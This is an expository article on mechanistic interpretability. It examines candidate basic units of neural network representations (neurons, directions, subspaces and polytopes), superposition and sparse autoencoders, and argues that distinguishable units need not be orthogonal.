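# Basic Units of Neural Network Representations: Distinguishability and Orthogonality

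## Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers each layer produces are the network's internal representation of the input at that stage. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a network does from these representations and the computations that connect them. They cannot explain a whole representation at once, so they look for parts, called units. A unit may be a single neuron, a direction in the space of possible representations, or a plane or larger subspace, and researchers still disagree about which of these is right.

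The basic units, whatever they turn out to be, are of little use to researchers who cannot tell them apart. Orthogonal units are automatically distinguishable, and researchers have often treated orthogonality as the ideal. However, networks seem to store more units than can all be orthogonal to one another in the available dimensions.

### Activations as vectors

Each neuron in a layer outputs one number for a given input, called its activation. The activations of a layer with $m$ neurons, listed in a fixed order, form a vector $h$ with $m$ coordinates, or equivalently a point in an $m$-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studies a small language model with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes corresponds to one point in a 512-dimensional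 space.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so for $(3, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$ it is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 0 = 6$. Dividing the dot product by the product of their lengths, here $5 \times 2$, gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is $6/10 = 0.6$, so the angle is about 53 degrees. For $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$, the dot product is $-12 + 12 = 0$, so the cosine is also zero, the angle is 90 degrees, and the vectors are orthogonal.

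Each neuron in the next layer computes a dot product, multiplying each incoming activation by a weight and adding up the results. Its weights therefore define a direction, and the neuron responds more strongly the further the activation vector extends in that direction.

Each neuron also corresponds to a direction in its layer's activation space, which is its coordinate axis. With two neurons, the axes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The neuron axes are orthogonal to one another in any number of dimensions. Almost all other directions, such as $(3, 4)$, mix more than one neuron.

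### Neurons as the first candidate

Single neurons were the obvious first candidate for the basic unit of representation, since neuroscientists had learned a good deal from recording individual brain cells. Artificial networks also offer a technical reason to study single neurons. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. This distinguishes the neuron axes from all other directions in the space, and training may align meaningful properties with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis, at least to a first approximation. There is therefore no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates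 to be meaningful.

Early results on image networks were encouraging. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. When they generated images to maximize such a neuron's activation, the images showed curves. When they rotated pictures of curves, the neuron's activation fell and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. They also set the weights of a replacement detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

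Other neurons respond to unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one meaning is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyze. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

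Doubts about neurons as basic units are older than these examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared individual high-level neurons with random combinations of neurons and found no difference in how meaningful they looked. They suggested that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), however, cites evidence from image networks that neuron axes match recognisable concepts more closely than random directions do. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since a neuron can match concepts better than a random direction does and still be a poor unit. Judging neurons by eye is also risky. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that found coherent patterns among the inputs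 that most activate a random direction about as often as among those that most activate a trained neuron.

### Features as directions

If neurons are not the units, directions are the natural next candidate. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "in French" or "mentions a dog" (stricter definitions compete). The linear representation hypothesis assigns each feature a direction. In the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it, the activations for an input $x$ are approximately a sum of feature values times directions:

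$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $f_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$ on input $x$, and $w_j$ is the feature's representation vector, the direction it adds to the activations when it is present. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The values can depend on the input in complicated ways, as they must for a feature like "in French".

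The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", suggesting that gender has its own direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions best describe every concept, from a weak version, in which they best describe only some. The evidence supports the weak version. Shi and colleagues review apparent exceptions, including days of the week and months of the year, which some language models arrange around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. A single direction cannot capture a circle, but researchers disagree about whether the circle is itself a feature or a by-product of several simpler ones.

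### Superposition

The formula allows $d$ to exceed $m$, the number of dimensions. A space with $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, though it holds far more that are nearly orthogonal. So when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Storing features this way is called superposition.

Features are harder to read accurately when their directions overlap. Suppose that, with two neurons, "in French" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "mentions a dog" has the direction $(0, 1)$. A text with a French value of 2 and a dog value of 1 produces the activations $(2, 1)$, and their dot product with $(1, 0)$ is exactly the French value, 2. If the dog direction is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$, the same text produces $(2.6, 0.8)$, and the French reading is 2.6. The extra 0.6 is interference, the contribution of one feature to the reading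 of another. A text that doesn't mention a dog has no such interference, so superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" after tracing a car detector through InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car neuron, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues then produced superposition in a very small network trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

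Any random set of directions has plenty of overlap, so Prieto and colleagues also require that the features be recoverable. In their definition, each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and there must be a decoder, a function from activations back to feature values, that recovers all of them to within a chosen error.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because features that outnumber the neurons have to share them. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as a counterexample from Shi and colleagues shows. It starts with two features, French and dogs, each on its own neuron axis, and rotates both directions by 45 degrees, to about $(0.71, 0.71)$ for French and $(-0.71, 0.71)$ for dogs. The second neuron is now polysemantic, since a French text without a dog sets it to 0.71 and so does a dog text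 in another language. Yet the two directions still have a dot product of zero, so taking the dot product of the activations with either one returns that feature's value without interference. Rotating the coordinates back recovers the original code. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) treats such rotated codes as a trivial case because they have the same geometry as the original, described with different axes.

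Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to remove superposition by training models in which very few neurons could be active, down to one at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the model predicts the token perfectly when the neuron is on and guesses among the other three when it is off, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Language-model training minimises this kind of loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

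A polysemantic neuron in a trained network therefore has several possible causes. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is one way to find a direction for a property that the researcher has named in advance. The researcher collects labelled inputs, such as French and non-French texts, records the activations $h$, and fits a vector $v$ and a constant $c$ so that $v \cdot h + c$ predicts the label. The probe vector $v$ is used to read a feature from the activations, whereas the representation vector $w$ is what the feature adds to them, and the two can differ.

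A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Olah imagines a layer with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on it by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although the layer has no "red" feature. The network also may not rely on what a probe detects. In one set of experiments that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers found single neurons that detect French text and disabled them. The loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

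Steering tests a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the network runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that moves a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe because it tests how the direction affects the network's output. But Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several structures the model uses to represent refusal.

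Both methods depend on someone having a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a larger one, and it has two parts. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of feature values $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from that list:

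$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are what training adjusts. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, a learned feature, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Theirs was overcomplete, meaning that it had more directions than the space has dimensions: in the run they studied most closely, 4,096 directions for 512 neurons, which they fitted to 8 billion activation vectors. The loss has two terms:

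$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large feature values and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the values in $z$ and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without setting any of the values to zero.

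The results made learned features the main alternative to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random learned features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to interpret on average. That comparison concerns what the directions mean to a human reader and leaves open whether they are the features the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the network's own features.

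### Right angles and the choice of unit

Later work has partly revived the case for neurons as basic units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits, the small sets of parts that together produce a particular behaviour, were as compact when built from neurons as from SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model matched its verbs to their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. In late layers, learned features that closely match a single neuron accounted for over half of all feature activations. The study also found that neurons are about as monosemantic as learned features at their strongest activations, but mix meanings over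 their full range.

Neuron axes are orthogonal, so every activation vector splits into neuron contributions in exactly one way, as Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*. Orthogonality also limits the number of units to the number of dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary can have more units, such as 4,096 directions in a 512-dimensional space, but they cannot all be orthogonal, and the same activation vector can in principle arise from different combinations of them. Hu and colleagues argue that losing this uniqueness need not matter, because orthogonality is only one way to keep units distinguishable.

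## What counts as a basic unit

Researchers apply at least four criteria for a basic unit, often without saying which. Some look for properties of the input that the network represents. Others want a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible, rather like the chemical elements. A more practical criterion is that researchers should be able to detect and change each unit separately. Finally, a unit may be something the network uses in its computation, as a program uses variables.

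An imaginary network that looks at coloured shapes is enough to pull these criteria apart. Each image shows one object, which is red, blue or green and is a circle, a triangle or a square. All nine combinations are equally common. In one layer the activations are the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, $h = c + s$. The three colour vectors have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in one plane. The three shape vectors do the same in a second plane, at right angles to the first, so the whole arrangement takes up four dimensions. There are at least three ways to divide these activations into units:

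- six directions, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on any image;
- nine directions, one for each combination such as "red circle", with one active on any image;
- two planes, one for colour and one for shape, both in use on every image.

All three rebuild the activations exactly, so the choice between them has to come from the criterion.

### Properties of the input

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and found problems with each. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. With nine kinds of image, that gives $2^9 = 512$ yes-or-no features, including "red circle or green square". Elhage and colleagues object that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, but this definition counts all three.

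A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. That probably excludes "red circle or green square", but people understand "red circle" as easily as "red", so the definition doesn't settle whether to count six directions or nine. It may also exclude too much, since AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures, could rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that units and human concepts often don't match one to one. They compared units extracted from networks with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings down into basic components. A few units matched a whole component, but more often several units from different layers jointly represented one component.

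Elhage and colleagues preferred a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It also depends on what a network that nobody has trained would do. That larger network might have a neuron for each colour and each shape, one for each colour-shape combination, or both. In a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind objected that the definition assumes the world already divides into properties and that a large network would give each its own unit.

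Elhage and colleagues emphasize a requirement they call decomposability more than any of these definitions. A researcher must be able to understand each feature without knowing the values of the others. In the example, "red" meets this requirement because its contribution to the activations is the same for a circle and a square.

### Unique, complete and indivisible

Completeness, the ability to rebuild every activation, doesn't distinguish between the three descriptions. Indivisibility rules out the nine combinations, because "red circle" is the sum of "red" and "circle", but it is hard to say when to stop dividing. In the DeepMind essay's example, it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog".

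Uniqueness fails even for the six directions. Take any vector $k$, add it to all three colour vectors, and subtract it from all three shape vectors:

$$(c_i + k) + (s_j - k) = c_i + s_j$$

Every direction has changed, but the activations are the same as before. Only the differences between colours and between shapes stay fixed. Those differences span the two planes, so the planes are better determined than the directions inside them.

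The training objective of a sparse autoencoder would lead to yet another choice, the nine divisible units. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty on feature values. With six directions, every image needs two values of 1, for a total of 2, while with nine it needs one value equal to the length of $c + s$, which is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Shifting the six directions by some $k$ cannot reverse this result, because the lengths of two vectors never add up to less than the length of their sum. The DeepMind essay uses the same example of three colours and three shapes to warn that an autoencoder with too many directions may memorise combinations, and that in the limit it could store one direction for every input. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained autoencoders do this.

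### Separately detectable and separately changeable

The practical criterion has a longer history in research on disentangled representations, which aims to train networks whose internal variables match the separate factors that vary in the data, such as an object's colour and position. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition. One definition requires that a change in a single dimension of the representation correspond to a change in only one factor. This ties every factor to one coordinate. A single coordinate suits brightness but not hue, which is circular.

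Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, started from transformations of the world instead. They imagine an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour. Each transformation changes one aspect of the object and leaves the other two alone. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under one kind of transformation and under no other. For two kinds, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ as the transformations and $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the parts of the representation in the two subspaces, the condition is

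$$(g_1, g_2) \cdot (v_1, v_2) = (g_1 \cdot v_1,\; g_2 \cdot v_2)$$

In the coloured-shapes network, the transformations are repainting an object and reshaping it. The two planes satisfy the condition, because repainting changes only the colour plane and reshaping changes only the shape plane. The nine combinations don't, because repainting or reshaping a red circle switches off "red circle". The six individual directions don't either, because repainting a red object blue changes both "red" and "blue". The penalty in a sparse autoencoder therefore favours nine directions, indivisibility favours six, and separate change favours two planes.

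Higgins and colleagues allow each subspace to have any number of dimensions, so colour might take up three (red, green and blue) or only one. The axes can point in any direction within the subspace. They also trained an existing type of disentangling network on images of the grid world. The network gave horizontal position, vertical position and colour (here a shade of grey) approximately separate coordinates, but it did not capture that each of them wraps round to its starting point.

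The definition only works once someone has chosen how to divide up the transformations. For example, if the three colours are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the shapes are numbered the same way, a layer could store the sum of the two numbers in one subspace and their difference in another, both modulo 3. Advancing colour and shape together changes only the sum, while advancing the colour and moving the shape back changes only the difference. The layer is therefore perfectly disentangled with respect to these two unnatural transformations. Higgins and colleagues accept that such divisions exist, and suggest that an agent could find the natural ones by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

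Sometimes the transformations limit the choice. Turning an object by 90 degrees around one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order. Rotations around the three axes are therefore not independent, and under this definition they must share a single subspace.

If most red objects in the training data are circles, colour and shape are correlated. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) adopts a causal definition under which they can still count as disentangled, provided that neither causes the other. It takes as a sign of separateness that every value of one feature can occur with every value of the other, even if some combinations are rare. This is a weaker condition than statistical independence.

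Detecting a unit and changing it can also require different vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain how this might happen when a network represents several things at once. If it simply added vectors, a red circle with a blue square would produce the same activations as a blue circle with a red square. One solution is to multiply the second object's vector $y$ by a fixed matrix $A$ before adding it to the first object's vector $x$, giving $x + Ay$. But "red" now has two vectors, $w$ for the first object and $Aw$ for the second. A probe could detect red objects from either vector or from their sum, while later layers may rely on the two to different degrees. The best combination of the two for steering would then differ from the best one for prediction. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports of this difference in real networks, but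 call their own explanation speculative.

### Independence without right angles

Higgins and colleagues' definition does not require the subspaces to be orthogonal. When the representation is a vector space $V$, they write the split as a direct sum, $V = V_1 \oplus V_2$, which means that every vector in $V$ is the sum of one vector from $V_1$ and one from $V_2$ in exactly one way. Two subspaces satisfy this if together they span $V$ and they are linearly independent, meaning they have only the zero vector in common. Neither condition involves angles, lengths or an inner product.

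The overlapping French and dog directions from the earlier example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, show the difference. A French value of 2 and a dog value of 1 produce $(2.6, 0.8)$, and no other pair of values gives this vector. Only the dog feature contributes to the second coordinate, so its value must be $0.8/0.8 = 1$, which leaves 2 for French. Raising the French value to 3 moves the activations to $(3.6, 0.8)$, and the same calculation still gives a dog value of 1, so the researcher has changed one unit without changing the other. The dot product with the dog direction rises from 2.2 to 2.8, however, so someone who uses it to read the dog value will see interference caused by the method of reading.

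Researchers nevertheless often go from requiring that basic units be distinct to requiring that they be orthogonal. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) does this explicitly, translating its criterion for basic units into a requirement that they occupy mutually orthogonal directions, so that they can be distinguished using inner products. Higgins and colleagues' definition shows that orthogonality is an extra assumption.

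Linear independence, however, limits the number of units. The dimensions of the subspaces in a direct sum add up to the dimension of the whole space, so a layer with $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ units. The two planes fit into the four dimensions of the coloured-shapes layer, but the six directions are not linearly independent, since the three colour vectors add up to zero. A direct sum therefore cannot describe superposition, in which units outnumber dimensions. Hu and colleagues instead require that each activation vector be a combination of at most $K$ units from the dictionary, and that no other such combination produce the same vector. They regard this as a precondition for monosemanticity, because a unit cannot have one definite meaning if researchers cannot tell it apart from other units or combinations of them.

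### Units of more than one dimension

If a plane can be a unit, researchers need a way to tell a genuine two-dimensional unit from two directions that merely lie side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They define a feature as a function that turns inputs into vectors with one or more coordinates. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in either of two ways:

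- The feature is separable if the two groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture if it consists of two parts that never occur together, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions. The breed of a dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

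The four-dimensional activations in the coloured-shapes network are separable into the colour plane and the shape plane. The colour triangle is a mixture, because a straight line through the red and blue corners contains two-thirds of the images. If colour instead varied smoothly around a circle of hues, no line would contain more than a tiny share of the images. The two coordinates also wouldn't be independent, since fixing one would leave at most two possible values for the other. The hue circle would therefore be an irreducible two-dimensional feature.

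Because the test allows only rotations, its result again depends on whether directions are orthogonal. Suppose two properties vary continuously and independently, but the network represents them along directions 53 degrees apart. Unless both follow normal distributions, no rotation makes the coordinates independent, so the test counts the pair as a single irreducible feature. Allowing any invertible change of axes would make them separable. The test also relies on statistical independence, so correlation alone can make two properties inseparable, unlike under the causal definition of disentanglement.

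Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to them. They measured separability by finding the rotation that leaves the least mutual information between the coordinates, and mixtures by finding the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. To find candidate features, they grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity. Rebuilding a circle from two directions would usually require both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so they expected the autoencoder to learn many similar directions around the circle instead, which would then form a group.

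Among 1,000 such groups from the language model GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th on a combined score, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. In each, the values lay in order around a circle. Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They then moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did.

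These results show that the circular plane carries enough information to determine the answer. They provide less evidence about how common such units are, since Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would, so a network can have a neatly arranged unit and still be unable to do the obvious calculation with it.

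### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday's position towards the previous or the following day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, steering it up to halfway towards the next day on the circle changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Steering it by the same distance along a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

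The space between the days also seems to be mostly empty. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations in an early layer around the ring at constant speed, the later activations changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They also took 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday. After subtracting the effect that the preceding text had on all seven days alike, they found that the activations fell into seven clusters. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle.

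The evidence about sensitivity is weaker than the evidence from natural text, because part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday words. Weekdays are also discrete, so a hue or a temperature might behave differently. Still, the results weaken the case for treating the weekday circle as a single two-dimensional unit. A line through two of the seven tight clusters contains two-sevenths of the points, which makes the feature more like the mixtures in Engels and colleagues' test. The plane still contains the information about the day, much as the colour plane contains three colours.

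### Features that share a subspace

Another approach is to keep the individual directions and work out which of them belong together. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to overlap. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share dimensions only to save space, which is possible because they rarely occur in the same text. Days of the week may share dimensions because the relations between them matter. The paper calls the first kind of interference incidental and the second structural, and argues that a plain list of directions discards the structural kind.

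Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. With the five vectors as the columns of a matrix $W$, the frame operator is

$$F = WW^\top = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches every vector in the rock-paper-scissors plane by 1.5 and every vector along the coin axis by 2. The plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, sets of vectors that it stretches by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Since $F$ is a sum over all the features, their order doesn't matter, and a researcher can recover the two groups without knowing in advance which features belong to which. Ivanov and colleagues calculate what share of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace,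 and in this example each feature lies entirely in one.

They also proved when this tidy arrangement must occur. Elhage and colleagues had measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

This gives $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ for rock and $\tfrac12$ for heads. The total for all five features is 3, which is the number of dimensions and therefore the maximum possible. When the total reaches this maximum, each feature must lie in a single eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 small networks on 1,024 artificial features, and the totals came close to the maximum. They have not shown that totals come this close in large language models.

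The coloured shapes show a weakness in using eigenspaces as units. The colour and shape triangles both have an eigenvalue of 1.5, so their planes merge into one four-dimensional eigenspace, and the frame operator alone cannot separate them. Adding a fourth, equally spaced shape would fix this. The method also allows features to overlap within a group but assumes that the groups are orthogonal to one another, because eigenspaces of $F$ always are. If the colour and shape planes were linearly independent but not orthogonal, the eigenspaces would mix colour with shape.

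### Regions of activation space

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions may be the wrong unit if the same direction means different things at different strengths. In a purely linear network, doubling the activations only doubles the output. In a network with ReLUs, it can also switch some later neurons on and others off. In one example, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar led an image network to classify it as a cheetah.

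Each ReLU neuron divides the space in two and is on in one half and off in the other. Many neurons cut the space into a huge number of regions with flat sides, called polytopes. Within one polytope the same neurons stay on, so the later layers together act as a single linear map plus a constant. A list of which neurons are on, written as ones and zeros, identifies the polytope. Neighbouring polytopes differ in only one neuron and usually transform activations in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that the basic unit is a group of nearby polytopes.

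Experiments on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2 gave the polytope proposal mixed support. Most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning, and clustering the lists of ones and zeros that identify polytopes also gave meaningful groups. In the image network, polytope boundaries were slightly but significantly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But when activations were scaled up, the predicted class unexpectedly often changed in places with few boundaries. Many of the directions extracted for comparison also had a single meaning across all the polytopes, which suggests that directions work better than the proposal implies.

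The main drawback of regions is that they don't combine. An activation vector can contain both "red" and "circle", but it lies in only one region. Black and colleagues note that dividing activations into clusters is like using a dictionary in which only one unit can be active at a time. The coloured shapes would therefore again need a separate unit for each of the nine combinations. They acknowledge that polytopes do not yet let us describe a network in parts that people can understand independently, and suggest combining polytopes with an overcomplete dictionary of directions.

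### Primitives of the computation

The criteria so far apply to the activations, and none requires the network to compute with the units. Suppose the next layer of the coloured-shapes network has to name the object's colour. It can ignore shape, and colour is a variable in its algorithm. If it instead has to produce an arbitrary code word for each combination, it may work like a lookup table with nine entries, and then "red circle" is the better candidate for a primitive. The activations could be identical in both cases, so their geometry alone is not enough to identify the primitives.

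In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it represents months in a circle and could in principle go halfway round. The features it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, and it uses the same features for other additions. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions on a closely related model, because moving the position on the circle changes which month enters the calculation even if the addition happens elsewhere. The circle may get its shape from which words occur together in the training text.

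Units that are not primitives can still be useful. If the network treats all red circles alike, and does the same for each of the other eight combinations of color and shape, a researcher can check nine cases and know how it behaves on every image. But a researcher who assumes that those nine cases are the variables of the algorithm may wrongly predict what the network will do with a yellow circle.

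The DeepMind essay criticizes a broader assumption that its author calls the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, directions represent all or nearly all features, which is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network. The author accepts only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis.

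One objection is that a network may need internal variables with no counterpart in the input. A program that repeats an operation ten times keeps a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter does by looking at the inputs that make it large. A second objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. When the chess program AlphaZero selects a move after searching many continuations, the reasons for the choice may lie in the search as a whole rather than in any variable. A network might likewise represent how a knight moves through many small mechanisms that together produce legal moves, without any direction that represents the rule.

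There are still theoretical reasons to expect features to be directions. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron can detect a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas other formats take several layers to read. A commenter on the essay added that a layer that sorts inputs by whether they have a property needs a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. The essay's author replied that the best evidence for directions is that researchers keep finding them. These arguments do not show that all of a network's representations take this form. Another commenter leaned weakly towards rejecting the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, because steering had worked poorly for many concepts in their own experiments. They cautioned that current methods cannot distinguish a network that lacks directions for some features from one whose directions people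 cannot interpret.

The disagreement matters most for plans to guarantee that a model is safe by inspecting all of its features. Ruling out every dangerous behaviour requires something close to the strong hypothesis to be true, whereas finding a direction for one such behaviour requires only the weak one. The essay suggests a possible test, which is that if a true set of features exists, a sufficiently wide and well-tuned sparse autoencoder should converge on it. Its author knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

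## Reading one unit without picking up others

There are infinitely many ways to split an activation vector into parts, so Hu and colleagues argue that researchers need a criterion for choosing one. Theirs is that each unit should be "detectable or manipulable without interfering with others". In a high-dimensional space, they say, this means that the units lie in mutually orthogonal directions, because inner products can then distinguish them. A layer has room for only so many orthogonal directions, so they relax the requirement to approximate orthogonality.

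Hu and colleagues concede that sparsity can keep units distinguishable without right angles. But even without sparsity, right angles are necessary only for detecting a unit by taking the dot product of the activations with the unit's own direction. This gap in their argument appears with only two units in two dimensions, both always active.

### The interference formula

Suppose the activations are a sum of feature values times representation vectors, $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$, and a researcher reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with a probe vector $v_i$. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the reading is

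$$v_i \cdot h = \sum_j f_j\,(v_i \cdot w_j) = f_i\,(v_i \cdot w_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(v_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Each number $v_i \cdot w_j$ is how much the reading of feature $i$ changes when feature $j$ increases by 1. The presence of feature $j$ inflates the reading if this number is positive and deflates it if the number is negative (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*).

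The reading is exact for all feature values only if $v_i \cdot w_i = 1$ and $v_i \cdot w_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$. Vectors that meet these conditions are biorthogonal, which means each probe vector is orthogonal to the representation vector of every other feature. The conditions don't require two representation vectors, or two probe vectors, to be orthogonal to each other.

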